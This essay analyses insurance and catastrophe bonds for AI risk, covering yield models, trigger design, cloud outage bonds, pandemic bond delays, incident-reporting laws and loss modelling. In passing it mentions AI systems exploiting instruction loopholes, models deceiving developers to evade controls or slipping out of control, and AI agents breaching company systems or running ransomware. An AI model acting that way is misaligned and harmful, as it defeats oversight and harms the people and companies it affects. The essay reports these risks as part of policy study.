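Another proposal, the 2026 "AI risk bonds", concerns misbehavior by current AI systems, such as exploiting a loophole in instructions or repeatedly giving confident false answers where accuracy matters. If a bond were triggered, investors' money would go straight from escrow to the victims. Each developer would write its own trigger before selling the bond, rather than use a standard list of events, on the grounds that outsiders cannot foresee how these systems will fail. Accredited auditors would rate the trigger and the developer's risk management, and investors would use the ratings to decide what yield to demand.

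A small model shows how the yield would respond. An investor has one dollar. A safe asset returns r dollars for certain, while the bond returns R dollars if nothing goes wrong and nothing at all if the trigger is met, which happens with probability q. The investor dislikes risk, to a degree measured by a, and values an outcome of w dollars at 1 − e^(−aw), so each further dollar is worth less than the last. Investors will move money between the two assets until both are equally attractive:

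1 − e^(−ar) = (1 − q)(1 − e^(−aR))

Solving for the bond's return gives

R = −(1/a) ln[1 − (1 − e^(−ar)) / (1 − q)]

With a = 1 and a safe return of 4% (r = 1.04), a 2% chance of a payout gives R = 1.078, a yield of 7.8%. The 3.8-point spread over the safe return is about 1.9 times the expected loss. That is slightly below the average multiple on new catastrophe bonds in mid-2026 and far below Reti and Weil's price for the same 2% risk. At a 10% chance of a payout, R rises to 1.267. Above about a 35% chance, no yield would be high enough, because an investor with these preferences puts a limited value on any gain, however large.

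The chance of a payout depends on the AI system. The model treats the system's overall impact as a random number, positive for good and negative for bad, that follows a bell-shaped curve with average μ and width s. The bond pays out if the impact falls to a trigger level τ or below, so

q = 1 / (1 + e^((μ − τ)/s))

Suppose the trigger is at −4, the average impact is 0 and the width is 1. Then q is 1.8% and R is 1.074. The model's first proposition is that a better average impact lowers the yield. If the developer makes its system safer and the average rises to 1, q falls to 0.7% and R to 1.052. The second proposition is that less uncertainty also lowers the yield, provided the average impact is above the trigger. If the average were still 0 but investors understood the system so poorly that the width was 2, q would be 11.9% and R would be 1.324. A developer could therefore save money by explaining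 its system better, even without changing it. The second proposition reverses if the average impact is below the trigger, because a wider spread then gives investors a better chance of avoiding a loss. The proposal sets that case aside because regulators or customers would probably already have rejected such a system.

The second proposition assumes that disclosure narrows the range of outcomes without changing the average. But if a developer published a bad record of near misses, investors might expect a worse average outcome, and the developer could end up paying more. It would then have a reason to withhold the record, unless investors assumed the worst of any developer that did.

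The model also leaves out everything else the investor owns. This matters for AI because an event bad enough to trigger the bond might also bring down the investor's shares. If the same event costs the investor L dollars elsewhere for each dollar in the bond, the equation becomes

e^(−aR) = e^(−ar) − e^(aL) (1 − e^(−ar)) q / (1 − q)

| Chance of a payout | Investor's other losses, per dollar in the bond | Required return R |
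|---|---|---|
| 2% | none | 1.078 |
| 2% | 50 cents | 1.104 |
| 2% | 1 dollar | 1.147 |
| 10% | none | 1.267 |

In the third row, investors want 10.7 percentage points more than the safe return for the same 2% risk, which is within Reti and Weil's range of 10–14%. Their high price may therefore be about right for a bond that loses money in a technology crash, even though their formula doesn't account for the crash.

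### Would the bonds make developers safer?

Both plans are meant to reward careful developers with cheaper cover. The reward in Reti and Weil's plan is small at first. A developer with $100 million of cover that improved its score enough to lower its annual cost from 14% to 10% of that cover would save $4 million a year. Reti and Weil say the leading labs already spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year on safety research and compliance, and $4 million would hardly change those budgets. With $1 billion of cover, the saving would be $40 million, which might get more attention. Making the index public might do more good than the savings, if customers and regulators used it to compare developers.

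Cover also gives a developer a reason to be less careful, because investors would bear part of the cost of an accident. The moving premium is meant to offset this moral hazard. With $100 million of cover, the problem is minor because the developer would still bear nearly all of a large loss.

A more serious problem with the plan that lets issuers write the trigger is that they can lower the yield they pay by making a payout unlikely. In the plan's model, a developer that moved the trigger from −4 to −8 without changing its system would cut the chance of a payout from 1.8% to 0.03%, and the yield from 7.4% to about 4.1%. Investors are supposed to penalize triggers that are too narrow, but they have no reason to do so, since a narrow trigger protects their money. Critics of Jamaica's hurricane bond complained that its conditions favored investors in this way. Investors would object to a vague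 trigger, which might cost them money unexpectedly, but someone else would have to represent the victims' interests, such as a regulator that set a minimum standard for triggers.

Auditors could in principle do this, but the developers would be paying them, just as issuers paid the rating agencies that gave AAA grades to mortgage securities before 2008. To address this conflict of interest, the proposal suggests that a neutral body assign auditors in rotation from an approved pool, that auditors do no consulting for the companies they rate, and that an oversight board review some reports at random. These rules would reduce bias but do little to make up for what auditors don't know. According to the proposal, an auditor can certify only that a developer manages its risks by the best current methods, so investors would still have to estimate a probability from that certificate.

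Some developers have a motive to buy cover that nobody requires. Anthropic warns in its filing for a stock market listing that the insurance industry as a whole may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. Hindustan Times reports that insurers sell specialist policies to the large AI companies partly as a way to reassure regulators and investors, because even a small policy shows that an outsider has examined the risk.

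But this motive weakens as the possible loss grows. If a company worth $200 billion causes $1 trillion of damage, its shareholders lose $200 billion and the victims go without most of the rest. Shareholders would pay the premium for cover on the other $800 billion, but the cover would mainly help the victims. Developers are also not automatically liable for every harm their systems cause, so a company might reasonably expect to owe less than the full damage. Reti and Weil suggest that regulators could require a minimum amount of cover for a license, as they do for nuclear plants and offshore drilling. Such a requirement would create most of the demand for the bonds, and for any other form of cover.

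### What full collateral buys

Ordinary insurance saves money by pooling risks, but a bond that holds $100 million in cash against a $100 million loss does not pool them. A developer could arrange similar cover itself by borrowing $100 million at 8% and putting the money in a trust for victims that earns 4%. The trust would cost $4 million a year. A 2% yearly chance of losing the whole amount would add an expected loss of $2 million, for a total of $6 million. Reti and Weil's bond would cost $10–14 million a year for the same cover.

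Victims would do equally well with a bond or a trust, because the cash is set aside in both. The extra $4–8 million for a bond protects the developer from debt after a disaster. The bond's investors would lose their money and have no claim on the company, whereas a developer that used a trust would still owe its lenders $100 million. This could matter a great deal to a company that a disaster might bankrupt, but very little to Alphabet. The proposal for AI risk bonds similarly defends full collateral as a guarantee that victims are paid even when an ordinary insurer might have failed.

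### The case for a mutual and a government backstop

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* gives catastrophe bonds only a modest role. Its corresponding author, Cristian Trout, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance start-up. Full collateral makes the bonds expensive, and they supply only about 0.5% of all cyber cover. The report also argues that a bond sale would probably reveal little about the danger of AI, because developers know far more than investors do and someone still has to do a costly risk assessment before the sale. Bonds therefore cannot replace standards, underwriting and audits.

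Reti and Weil partly agree, since their index depends on audits. They think small, custom-made bonds could be sold while the index matures, and that confidence would then build. Trout and his colleagues expect insurers to learn first from the many ordinary losses of businesses that use AI agents, and to apply those methods to AI developers later. That approach seems more likely to work than Reti and Weil's, because a bond that rarely pays out gives investors few chances to learn whether its price was right. Reti and Weil also argue that a failure to sell the bonds would be a warning that AI is riskier than developers or regulators have assumed. It might be, but investors could also decline to buy because the trigger was confusing or the bond was too small to be worth studying.

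For the largest losses, Trout and his colleagues suggest several layers of coverage. Developers would first insure one another through a mutual, a not-for-profit insurer owned by its customers. The report credits the nuclear power industry's mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, with helping that industry police itself. A mutual of AI developers would have very few members, though, and an accident at one could hurt the share prices and revenue of the others just when they had to pay.

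The government would cover losses above the private layers. The report's model is the Price-Anderson Act, the US law on nuclear accidents. Under it, ordinary insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of damage, the nuclear industry jointly covers about the next $13 billion, and the government backs the rest. Reti and Weil's initial $350–500 million would be about enough for the first layer. If five AI developers shared a second layer of $13 billion equally, each would owe up to $2.6 billion after an accident at any one of them.

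Trout's main argument for the top layer is that the government already provides it for free. It could not credibly promise to refuse emergency relief after a disaster, so developers can count on some help whatever they do. If it commits to help in advance, it can ask developers for premiums, security measures and more openness in return. It could also share summary scores, which private evaluators could not produce, from classified tests of how much a model helps with cyberattacks or weapons. The Price-Anderson system has earned the government a little money.

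The effects of a government backstop depend heavily on its terms. The US program for terrorism insurance, set up after September 11, gave insurers the confidence to return to the market, but Trout and his colleagues call it a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it made companies less careful. Some industry officials are already asking for a government backstop for AI liability, according to Hindustan Times. Artemis reports that Swiss Re, which would benefit from selling more private cover, considers data centers insurable by private companies but sees a role for governments in cyber catastrophes, pandemics and nuclear liability.

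## What event could the contract name, and who would certify it?

One reader of Reti and Weil's essay on AI Frontiers suspected that the trigger conditions for their bond were the hard part. The reader asked whether damage would count if an AI system tricked a person into helping it, if systems from several labs acted together, or if AI helped someone obtain a biological weapon that a human then used. If the contract does not answer such questions in advance, the two sides will probably argue about them in court.

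A good trigger should pass five tests:

1. People outside the contract can observe the event.
2. Someone can show that AI caused it.
3. The certifier can confirm it quickly.
4. Nobody with money at stake can easily cause it or hide it.
5. The payout comes close to the holder's own loss.

These tests matter most for losses caused by AI. For an AI investment bust, a contract can already use a missed debt payment as its trigger, which the committee for credit default swaps certifies. After an AI takeover, there might be nobody left to certify it, so a contract could only name an earlier warning, such as an official finding that a lab had lost control of a model.

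The table applies the tests to five possible triggers.

| Trigger | Observable? | Shows AI was the cause? | Quick? | Hard to cause or hide? | Close to the holder's loss? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court-awarded damages | Yes | Yes, if the court rules on it | No, often years | Mostly, but the parties can settle | Close for whoever owes or receives the damages |
| Provider outage, in hours | Yes, from outside | No | Yes, within days | Mostly | Good for lost business, useless for other harm |
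| Index of AI-attributed losses | Only as an estimate | Depends on the index's definitions | Months | Yes, if the index is broad | Good for insurers, poor for one company |
| Official incident report | Usually confidential | Yes, by a legal definition | Fast to officials, slow to the public | No, the developer files it | Poor |
| Escrow on detection, payment after a ruling | Yes | Yes, at the ruling | Quick to set money aside, slow to pay | Mostly, since a court checks the claim | Close for the plaintiffs |

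### Cumulus Re, the nearest working precedent

Hannover Re, a German reinsurer, covers many cyber insurers, so a long outage at one big cloud company could bring it claims from all of them at once. It has bought protection through three one-year bonds, worth $13.75 million in 2024, $20 million in 2025 and $35 million in 2026. They are the only parametric deals among the 14 cyber catastrophe bonds listed in Artemis' *Hannover Re renews Cumulus Re parametric cloud outage cat bond at $35m* (2026).

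The 2026 bond pays after sustained downtime at Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud in certain major US and EU regions (groups of data centers that each serve one area), according to Parametrix's *Cumulus Re cat bond renews 75% larger* (2026). The contract sorts the regions into three tiers by potential exposure, each with its own payout formula. The formulas are private, but an outage in Amazon's largest region presumably costs investors more than the same outage in a minor one. The first two bonds required the covered services to be down for more than 24 hours. The third has a somewhat different waiting time, which the companies have not published.

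Parametrix, a New York firm, monitors the three clouds itself and had recorded more than 2,600 outages by 2025. It used that record to model the risk, and as calculation agent it also determines whether an outage qualifies.

The companies disclosed no price, but Artemis' *Cumulus Re (Series 2026-1)* (2026) reports that investors paid 93% of face value for notes that appear to pay no interest. On that basis, they paid $32.55 million in the spring of 2026 and will receive $35 million in April 2027 if no outage qualifies, a return of about 7.5%. If a qualifying outage would cost them everything, they would break even on average at a 7% chance of one, or about 3% if they could have earned 4% on safe assets instead. They presumably think the chance is lower, since they want a profit.

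Araullo (2026) reports in *Parametrix issues largest Cumulus Re cat bond for cloud risks* that the first two bonds expired without paying. The second was tested on October 20, 2025, when Amazon Web Services had problems for almost 15 hours and thousands of companies lost some or all of their services. That was well short of the trigger's 24 hours, and the contract also sets a severity threshold for each covered service, according to Artemis' *Amazon AWS outage not a catastrophe for parametric cyber* (2025). Parametrix says that services were completely unavailable for only about two and a half hours, and that Amazon's repairs then greatly reduced the impact for more than half of the users in the region.

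Other contracts did pay for the same outage. Parametrix also sells ordinary outage policies, and it gave insurers a breakdown of the event within hours, according to Artemis' *Parametrix pays claims swiftly after AWS outage triggers parametric policies* (2025). It told brokers within 24 hours which clients were affected and aimed to finish paying within two weeks of clients confirming their losses. The insurer AIG has since launched a policy with a two-hour waiting period. Hannover Re could presumably have bought a bond with a shorter wait, but it would have paid much more to cover outages whose losses it can afford.

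Where an outage happens can matter as much as how long it lasts. In March 2026, drone strikes damaged three Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, and Amazon expected a prolonged recovery, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). That outage was outside the regions that the Cumulus Re bonds cover, however long it lasted.

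### Why a model's mistakes are harder to certify

A monitoring firm can check whether a cloud service is working by sending it a request. It doesn't need the provider's help, and it doesn't need to know why the service failed or who lost money. It can also use thousands of shorter outages to estimate how rare a 24-hour outage is.

A model that is causing harm usually keeps responding to requests. If a hospital's scheduling agent cancelled the wrong operations, the system would appear to be working normally from outside. Someone would have to work out what the agent did, what a competent employee would have done and how much of the hospital's loss came from the difference. Most of the evidence would be in the hospital's or the developer's logs.

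Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, make a similar argument about a defect in a model that thousands of companies use. A hurricane comes from outside the insurance market and anyone can measure its strength, whereas a faulty model update has no obvious scale of severity. They conclude that catastrophe bonds for this risk have not formed "because there is no accepted parametric trigger". The triggers they consider include an outage, the withdrawal of a faulty version and the suspension of a model, but any of these might happen without causing much insured loss. Of six ways to share the risk, they expect catastrophe bonds to arrive fifth, just ahead of a government backstop, and only once there is enough incident data to define a trigger.

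Their argument is convincing for a model that behaves badly, but less so for one that stops working. The AIG policy draws on monitoring of more than 9,000 software and technology providers, according to Artemis' *AIG launches parametric cloud outage insurance working with Parametrix* (2026). A firm could presumably monitor the connection through which companies use an AI model in the same way, and a bond like Cumulus Re could then cover outages. That would help a business that can't operate without the model, but an outage is one of the least frightening ways for AI to fail.

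Leung and colleagues also rate the moral hazard of such a bond as low, because the companies buying the protection do not control the model. In Reti and Weil's bond, however, the developer buys the protection. The developer can withdraw its own model or take it offline whenever it likes, so neither event could safely trigger a payout.

### Courts, loss indices and escrow

A court is the most credible body to decide whether an AI system caused a loss, but a ruling may take years, and the parties can settle without one. Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright payment came from a settlement, so a contract that counted only damages awarded at trial would have excluded it. If settlements did count, a developer with cover might agree to a generous one at the expense of the investors who bear the loss. The contract would then need a rule for checking whether a settlement was reasonable, and someone to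 apply it.

An index of AI losses could be modeled on a cyber insurance bond from December 2023, listed by the Geneva Association, an insurance research body. Swiss Re's payout from that bond depended on the whole industry's cyber losses, as estimated by a firm called PERILS. For an AI index, someone would also have to decide which losses to include. Leung and colleagues describe break-ins that spread through stolen access permissions and could count at once as a cyberattack, an AI agent's failure and a liability claim that the insurer has excluded. Such decisions can matter a lot even for tornadoes, as the reclassified Kansas storm in the Mariah Re bond showed.

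The available data would also make a poor index. A companion paper by the same group matched AI threats to 3,054 publicly documented incidents from 2024 to 2026. The records give some idea of how common and serious each threat is, but they don't show what insurers paid. Losses are hard to estimate even for well-documented events. Four days after the Amazon outage, the modelling firm CyberCube put insured losses between $38 million and $581 million. Nobody disputed when the outage happened, but that estimate could not settle whether losses had passed a threshold of, for example, $300 million. The range should narrow over several months as claims come in.

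A compromise is to move the bond's principal into escrow as soon as someone detects an event and release it after a court ruling. This would protect victims if the developer went bankrupt during the case, and investors couldn't reclaim the money if the bond matured before the verdict. But victims would still have to wait for the ruling, and a false accusation could tie up investors' money for years. The contract could require a judge to find the claim plausible before the money moved, and limit how long it stayed in escrow. A victim that needs money sooner, such as a hospital with wages to pay, would probably need a second, smaller contract that pays out based on a simple measurement.

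### Incident reports as evidence

New laws require AI developers to report serious incidents, which sounds like a ready-made trigger for a contract. In California, a developer of the most advanced models must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, according to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Critical safety incidents include losing control of a model in a way that kills or injures someone, and deceptive behavior by a model that gets around its developer's controls and materially increases catastrophic risk, according to the National Law Review. Someone who fears an AI takeover might want a contract that pays when a developer reports one of these incidents.

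The reports are confidential. California exempts them from public records requests, and CalMatters (2025) notes that even the legislators and governor who receive them may see redacted versions. From January 2027 the state will publish a yearly summary without names. A contract could pay if a summary mentioned at least one loss of control, but the holder might wait a year for the summary, and the state can leave out details that would reveal trade secrets or endanger security. Developers must report the date, a short description, their reasons for considering the incident critical, and whether it involved internal use of the model, but they don't have to say how much money anyone lost.

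New York's version takes effect on January 1, 2027, and gives developers 72 hours to report instead of 15 days, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The report must contain the same information. Illinois has also passed a law that includes incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). All three laws could change during the life of a bond. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes a bill in Congress that would limit the incident reporting states can require, although one of the bill's sponsors now wants to let stricter state laws stand.

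In the European Union, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* points out that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, so a contract that paid on the filing alone might pay out when wrongdoing is only suspected. Providers of high-risk AI systems were due to start reporting to national authorities in August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). The EU has since postponed its obligations for high-risk systems, to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), and the reporting duty will probably be delayed too.

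A bond could get around the secrecy by requiring the developer to send the bond's calculation agent a copy of every report. This is feasible if the developer sponsors the bond, but a hospital or insurer that wanted protection against the developer's model would have no right to the reports.

### How the pandemic bonds paid late

Adding conditions to a trigger reduces the risk of paying on a false alarm, but it can also delay payment in a real disaster. In 2017 the World Bank sold $320 million of pandemic bonds and arranged $105 million of similar swaps, with donors paying the premiums, so that the poorest countries would get money quickly in an epidemic. For a coronavirus, the World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) lists six conditions that all had to hold:

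- at least 12 weeks had passed since the outbreak began
- there were at least 250 cases
- there were at least 250 deaths in countries eligible for World Bank loans
- at least two countries had 20 deaths each
- more than 20% of the reported cases were confirmed
- cases in the eligible countries were growing exponentially

AIR Worldwide, the calculation agent, checked the growth condition by comparing one week's data with the next week's, and reported three days later. Euromoney's *When will coronavirus Covid-19 trigger the World Bank's pandemic bond* dates the 12-week wait from December 31, 2019. The table's dates from April 9 onward come from the World Bank and Artemis' *IBRD CAR 111-112* (2017).

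| Date in 2020 | What happened |
|---|---|
| March 24 | The 12-week wait ended |
| April 9 | AIR found that the growth condition had not been met, so the bonds did not pay |
| April 17 | AIR reported that it had been met as of March 31, which released $195.84 million |
| April 27 | The fund's steering body divided the money among 64 countries |
| September 30 | The last of the money had reached them |

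Covid-19 had killed more than 100,000 people worldwide when AIR first found that the conditions for a payout had not been met, according to Gulf Times. Artemis suggests that the growth figure may have been low because it included China, where the outbreak was slowing. If so, the slowdown in China hid the early spread in poorer countries.

The bonds also paid nothing for the Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018. By that December, enough people had died for a 30% payout on the riskier notes, but the outbreak did not meet the other conditions. Felix Stein of the University of Edinburgh called the bonds' payouts "too expensive, too slow and too small" even at their maximum. The economist Lawrence Summers called the whole facility "an embarrassing mistake", as *The devil's in the detail* recounts.

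The World Bank's best defense is that the poorest countries had only 0.62% of the world's reported cases when the conditions were met, so the money came fairly early in their own epidemics, although limited testing probably hid many cases. The conditions also had sensible purposes, since an outbreak that is already dying out doesn't need emergency money and a confirmation test guards against panic over an ordinary illness.

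Requiring all the conditions to be met makes a payout less likely. If each of six conditions has a 90% chance of being met in time during a real disaster, and the chances are independent, all six will be met only 53% of the time. The pandemic conditions were not independent, so the chance of meeting them all was probably higher. A clause for AI harm would also need several conditions, on the cause, the size of the loss, the type of system and the date, and AI has no equivalent of the World Health Organization's case counts to check them against.

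### A sample clause

Suppose someone wants protection against AI agents that break into companies. A loose clause might read:

> The contract pays $100 million if, before December 31, 2027, an AI agent gains unauthorized access to a company's computer systems and the company publicly confirms it.

A strict clause might read:

> The contract pays $100 million if an AI agent gains unauthorized access to a company's computer systems before December 31, 2027, without any person having instructed it to; the company suffers at least $100 million of direct losses within 180 days; and the forensic firm named in this contract certifies these facts from the system logs.

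An incident from October 2026 is a good test case. The security startup Cathedral said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026) reports that Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no model weights, source code or conversations. Anthropic said Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken the rules of its bug bounty program, which invites outsiders to look for security flaws. Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

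The loose clause would probably pay the full $100 million for an intrusion that did little known damage. The seller could still argue that the intrusion was not "unauthorized", because the bug bounty gave Cathedral permission to look for flaws. The strict clause would pay nothing, because people at Cathedral had set the agents to work and there is no sign of a loss near $100 million.

The table shows how both wordings, and a third without the condition about human instructions, would apply to this incident and three others. The last two incidents are hypothetical.

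| Incident | Loose | Strict | Strict, but people may have instructed the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cathedral's agents enter Anthropic's systems | Probably pays | Pays nothing | Pays nothing |
| An OpenAI agent breaks into Hugging Face | Pays if Hugging Face confirms it | Depends on the loss and the agent's instructions | Depends on the loss |
| Criminals use agents to destroy a hospital group's records, at a cost of $200 million | Pays if the hospital group confirms it | Pays nothing | Pays if the firm can show that an agent did it |
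| A hospital's own agent wrongly cancels thousands of operations | Pays nothing | Pays nothing | Pays nothing |

The third wording is probably the best for a hospital group insuring itself, which would not care whether a criminal or a runaway agent destroyed its records. But the group would have trouble proving that an agent was responsible. Criminals rarely announce that they used AI agents, as Anthropic's intruders did, and the victim's logs might show only that someone had entered very quickly. The group might do better to buy cover against any cyberattack and leave AI out of the contract. None of the clauses would help with the cancelled operations, because the hospital's agent had permission to use the system.

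A strict clause also needs the victim's cooperation, so it suits a hedge better than a public bet. A hospital group buying its own cover can agree to open its logs to a forensic firm. But if two strangers bet on a break-in at Anthropic, the firm they choose has no right to see Anthropic's logs, so they would have to rely on public statements.

### Manipulation and inside information

The loose clause would be easy to trigger on purpose. Suppose an exchange offers a version that pays $1 and trades at 2 cents. A security firm as skilled as Cathedral but less scrupulous could buy $50,000 of contracts, break into a company within a day and collect $2.5 million. Requiring $100 million of damage would remove most of this temptation, since few people would commit a crime that large for a few million dollars. Capping each trader's position would also help. Catastrophe bonds are safer in this respect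 because the payout goes to a known sponsor, who is normally covering its own loss.

A developer could hide an event more easily than cause one, and whether it would want to hide one depends on who receives the money. In the 2026 proposal for AI risk bonds, the payout goes to victims, and a developer whose bond pays out would presumably face higher yields on its next one. It would therefore have a strong incentive to describe a serious failure as a minor bug. California's penalty for breaking its reporting law is at most $1 million per violation, which is small compared with the cost of a triggered bond. Under Reti and Weil's plan, the developer receives the money, so it might exaggerate the damage instead.

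Some people would also know about an AI incident long before other traders did. A lab's employees might know about a dangerous failure for weeks before anyone outside heard of it, and its auditors and the officials who read its confidential report might also learn of it before the public. Any of them could buy protection cheaply from a seller who didn't know. A contract could ban these people from trading and refuse to pay for events discovered before the purchase, but the seller would still need to find out who knew what and when. A seller who doubted they could do that would charge everyone more. This is less of a problem for cloud outage bonds. Investors in the 2025 Cumulus Re bond got access to a private dashboard showing the state of the covered cloud regions in real time, according to Insurance Journal's *Hannover Re Renews Cloud Outage Catastrophe Bond, Structured by Parametrix* (2025),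 but this gives them little advantage over outsiders because a cloud outage is public within minutes and few people trade the bonds.

The certifier can have interests of its own. Parametrix modelled the risk for Cumulus Re, arranged the bond and now determines whether it pays, using its own data. It has good reason to be fair, since it needs repeat business from both Hannover Re and the investors, but outsiders can't easily check its work. Jamaica's hurricane bond relied on public measurements that the US National Hurricane Center would have made anyway. No public agency yet makes such measurements of harm caused by AI.

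## Could anyone put a price on it?

Before buying a bond, investors want a clear trigger, a trusted certifier and an estimate of how often they should expect to lose money. For hurricanes and earthquakes, specialist modelling firms provide that estimate.

### From simulated events to an expected loss

A modelling firm starts with a long list of events that could happen. It gives each one a yearly chance, which is its frequency, and works out what the event would cost the sponsor, which is its severity. The bond's terms turn each cost into a share of principal lost. Then

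expected loss = the sum, over all events, of (yearly chance × share of principal lost)

Cyber insurers use the same method for computer attacks and outages. In late 2025 Beazley offered investors a tranche that covered part of its losses between $1 billion and $1.4 billion from a cyber event. According to Artemis, the modelled yearly chance of any loss to investors was 0.98%, and the expected loss was 0.82%. The next table uses the same limits and three invented events to show how such figures can arise.

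| Invented event | Yearly chance | Insurer's loss | Share of principal lost | Adds to expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day-long outage at one cloud company | 5% | $0.4 billion | None | 0 |
| Week-long outage at one cloud company | 0.3% | $1.2 billion | 50% | 0.15% |
| Ransomware that spreads worldwide | 0.7% | $1.8 billion | 100% | 0.70% |
| **Total for the bond** | | | | **0.85%** |

The expected loss depends heavily on how large the losses are. If every loss is half the modeller's estimate, no event reaches $1 billion and the expected loss is zero. If every loss is three times the estimate, the common day-long outage costs $1.2 billion and wipes out half the principal, and the expected loss rises to 3.5%.

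Errors of that size are quite possible. After Microsoft 365, the office software service, went down in the autumn of 2026, projected losses for the cyber insurance industry ranged from $100 million to $1 billion (Willard, 2026, *Microsoft 365 outage losses expected well-below cyber cat bond attachments*). The early estimates for Amazon's 2025 outage were even further apart.

### What a model of AI losses would lack

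Hurricane modellers have long records of storms and a good understanding of how storms behave. A modeller of AI accidents would have a few years of data, and a few years without an accident are very weak evidence about how likely rare events are. If an event has a yearly chance p, the chance of n years without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. At the usual 95% confidence level, three years without an event therefore rule out only yearly chances above 63%. Ruling out a 2% yearly chance would take almost 150 years without an event.

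Cyber modellers have the same difficulty. CyberCube's *Cyber risk modeling* explains that they rely on simulated scenarios because insurers have limited loss data and attackers change their methods. But they can check their models against smaller events. Mican's *What recent cyber incidents really taught us about cyber catastrophe risk* describes how the modelling firm Moody's tests its model against each reported incident and recalibrates it when it performs badly. Amazon's long outage in October 2025, for example, let the firm check its estimates of how much businesses depend on the cloud.

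AI incidents are harder to use this way because they have so little in common. *AI Catastrophe Risk*, written by Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum for CyberCube, sorts them into six families, ranging from copyright claims over training data to failures in the AI supply chain. Its examples include a $243 million verdict against Tesla over a fatal crash and JadePuffer, a ransomware operation in July 2026 that an AI agent carried out from start to finish. The Tesla verdict does not help anyone estimate how often an agent will spread ransomware. The paper does not give a yearly probability for any of the six families.

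A modeller also needs to know what the sponsor stands to lose. This is harder to establish for AI than for houses, which stay in one place and whose addresses the insurer has. Laux and colleagues point out that an outside scan can show that a company uses Claude but not what for. The company's answers to a questionnaire soon go out of date. A hospital group might use a model to draft letters in January and to schedule operations by June. The same fault would then do far more damage, although the terms of the bond had not changed.

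Finally, the technology would have to stay roughly the same for the life of the bond. According to CyberCube's *Cyber Insurance in the Age of Claude Mythos* (2026), a newly discovered flaw in Windows and the spread of ransomware for hire raised US cyber insurers' loss ratio (claims as a share of premiums) by an average of 30 points in 2019. Insurers as a group recognized this only in early 2020, when they published their annual results. CyberCube's current settings give a 25% chance of a 10-point rise in a year, a 10% chance of a 20-point rise, and a chance in the low single digits of another rise like 2019's. An insurer can raise its prices at the next annual renewal, but the terms of a three-year bond are largely fixed, and AI companies would probably release several new generations of models in that time.

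### How far apart the estimates are

No one appears to have published a forecast of the yearly chance of a defined, insurable AI accident. Forecasters have mostly tried to predict when AI will reach some level of ability, and turning such a date into an expected loss takes many further guesses. An AI investment bust is easier to forecast because the event is clearer. Credit default swaps and Polymarket both implied about a one-in-five chance that CoreWeave would fail by the end of 2027.

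Well-informed people disagree about whether the risk of harm caused by AI has changed much at all. In April 2026 the chief executive of the insurer Arch called Anthropic's Claude Mythos model a threat that could greatly increase the speed and scale of cyber losses, according to Intelligent Insurer's *Anthropic’s Mythos a ‘real, current threat’ to the cyber market* (2026). Two months later Jim Williamson, who runs the insurer Everest, accused the media of exaggeration and said the industry was in "the same arms race we were before AI", according to Insurance Journal's *Mythos Myths* (2026).

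Expert opinion has also moved quickly. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *AI Generates Single Point of Failure Rethink* describes a 2025 presentation by the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter, which had consulted the two leading cyber modellers, CyberCube and Cyence. Both thought that companies did not yet depend on AI widely enough for one failure to disrupt a large share of them at once. In 2026 Laux and his colleagues at CyberCube counted failures in the AI supply chain among the most systemic AI risks, since they could affect every user of a model at once. Both judgments may have been right at the time, but a three-year bond is hard to price if the risk could change this much during its term.

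If informed estimates of the annual probability of some AI event ranged from, for illustration, 0.5% to 10%, the break-even premium on $100 million of cover would be between $500,000 and $10 million a year. At 2.29 times the expected loss, the average for new catastrophe bonds in mid-2026, the premium would be between $1.1 million and $22.9 million a year. Reti and Weil's 2% is a guess within a range like this.

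Disagreement on this scale can prevent a sale. A developer that puts the chance of a payout at 0.5% might pay 3% for cover, but an investor who puts it at 10% would want more than 10%. If their beliefs were reversed, the two could easily agree on a price, but the investor should ask why the developer was so willing to pay it.

### Cyber bonds as a test

Cyber catastrophe bonds show how investors price a risk that is new to them. Insurers began selling them in 2023 and had issued about $800 million by late 2024, according to *Catalysing Cyber Risk Transfer to Capital Markets* (Pain, 2024). Investors demanded high returns to hold them. *Catastrophe Bond Market Growth Accelerates, As Loss Multipliers Compress* (2026), from the rating agency AM Best, announces a report comparing early and later deals, and Artemis' *Novelty premium in cyber cat bonds has reduced* quotes the report's figures for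 cyber. Artemis' *Cyber cat bond “innovation premium” largely eroded* gives the averages for Beazley's bonds.

| | 2024 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Beazley: average expected loss | 1.15% | 1.39% |
| Beazley: average yearly premium | 12.25% | 8.83% |
| Beazley: average loss multiple | 10.71 | 6.84 |
| Beazley: range of multiples | 10.5–11.3 | 5.1–8.5 |
| Chubb: multiple | 6.7 | 5.4 |
| Cyber bond capacity at year-end | $785 million | $1.235 billion |

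Beazley's bonds became cheaper even as they became riskier, but they were still expensive compared with the wider market, where the average multiple in the last quarter of 2025 was 2.44. At that multiple, Beazley would have paid about 3.4% a year on its $300 million bond instead of 8.83%, saving roughly $16 million annually.

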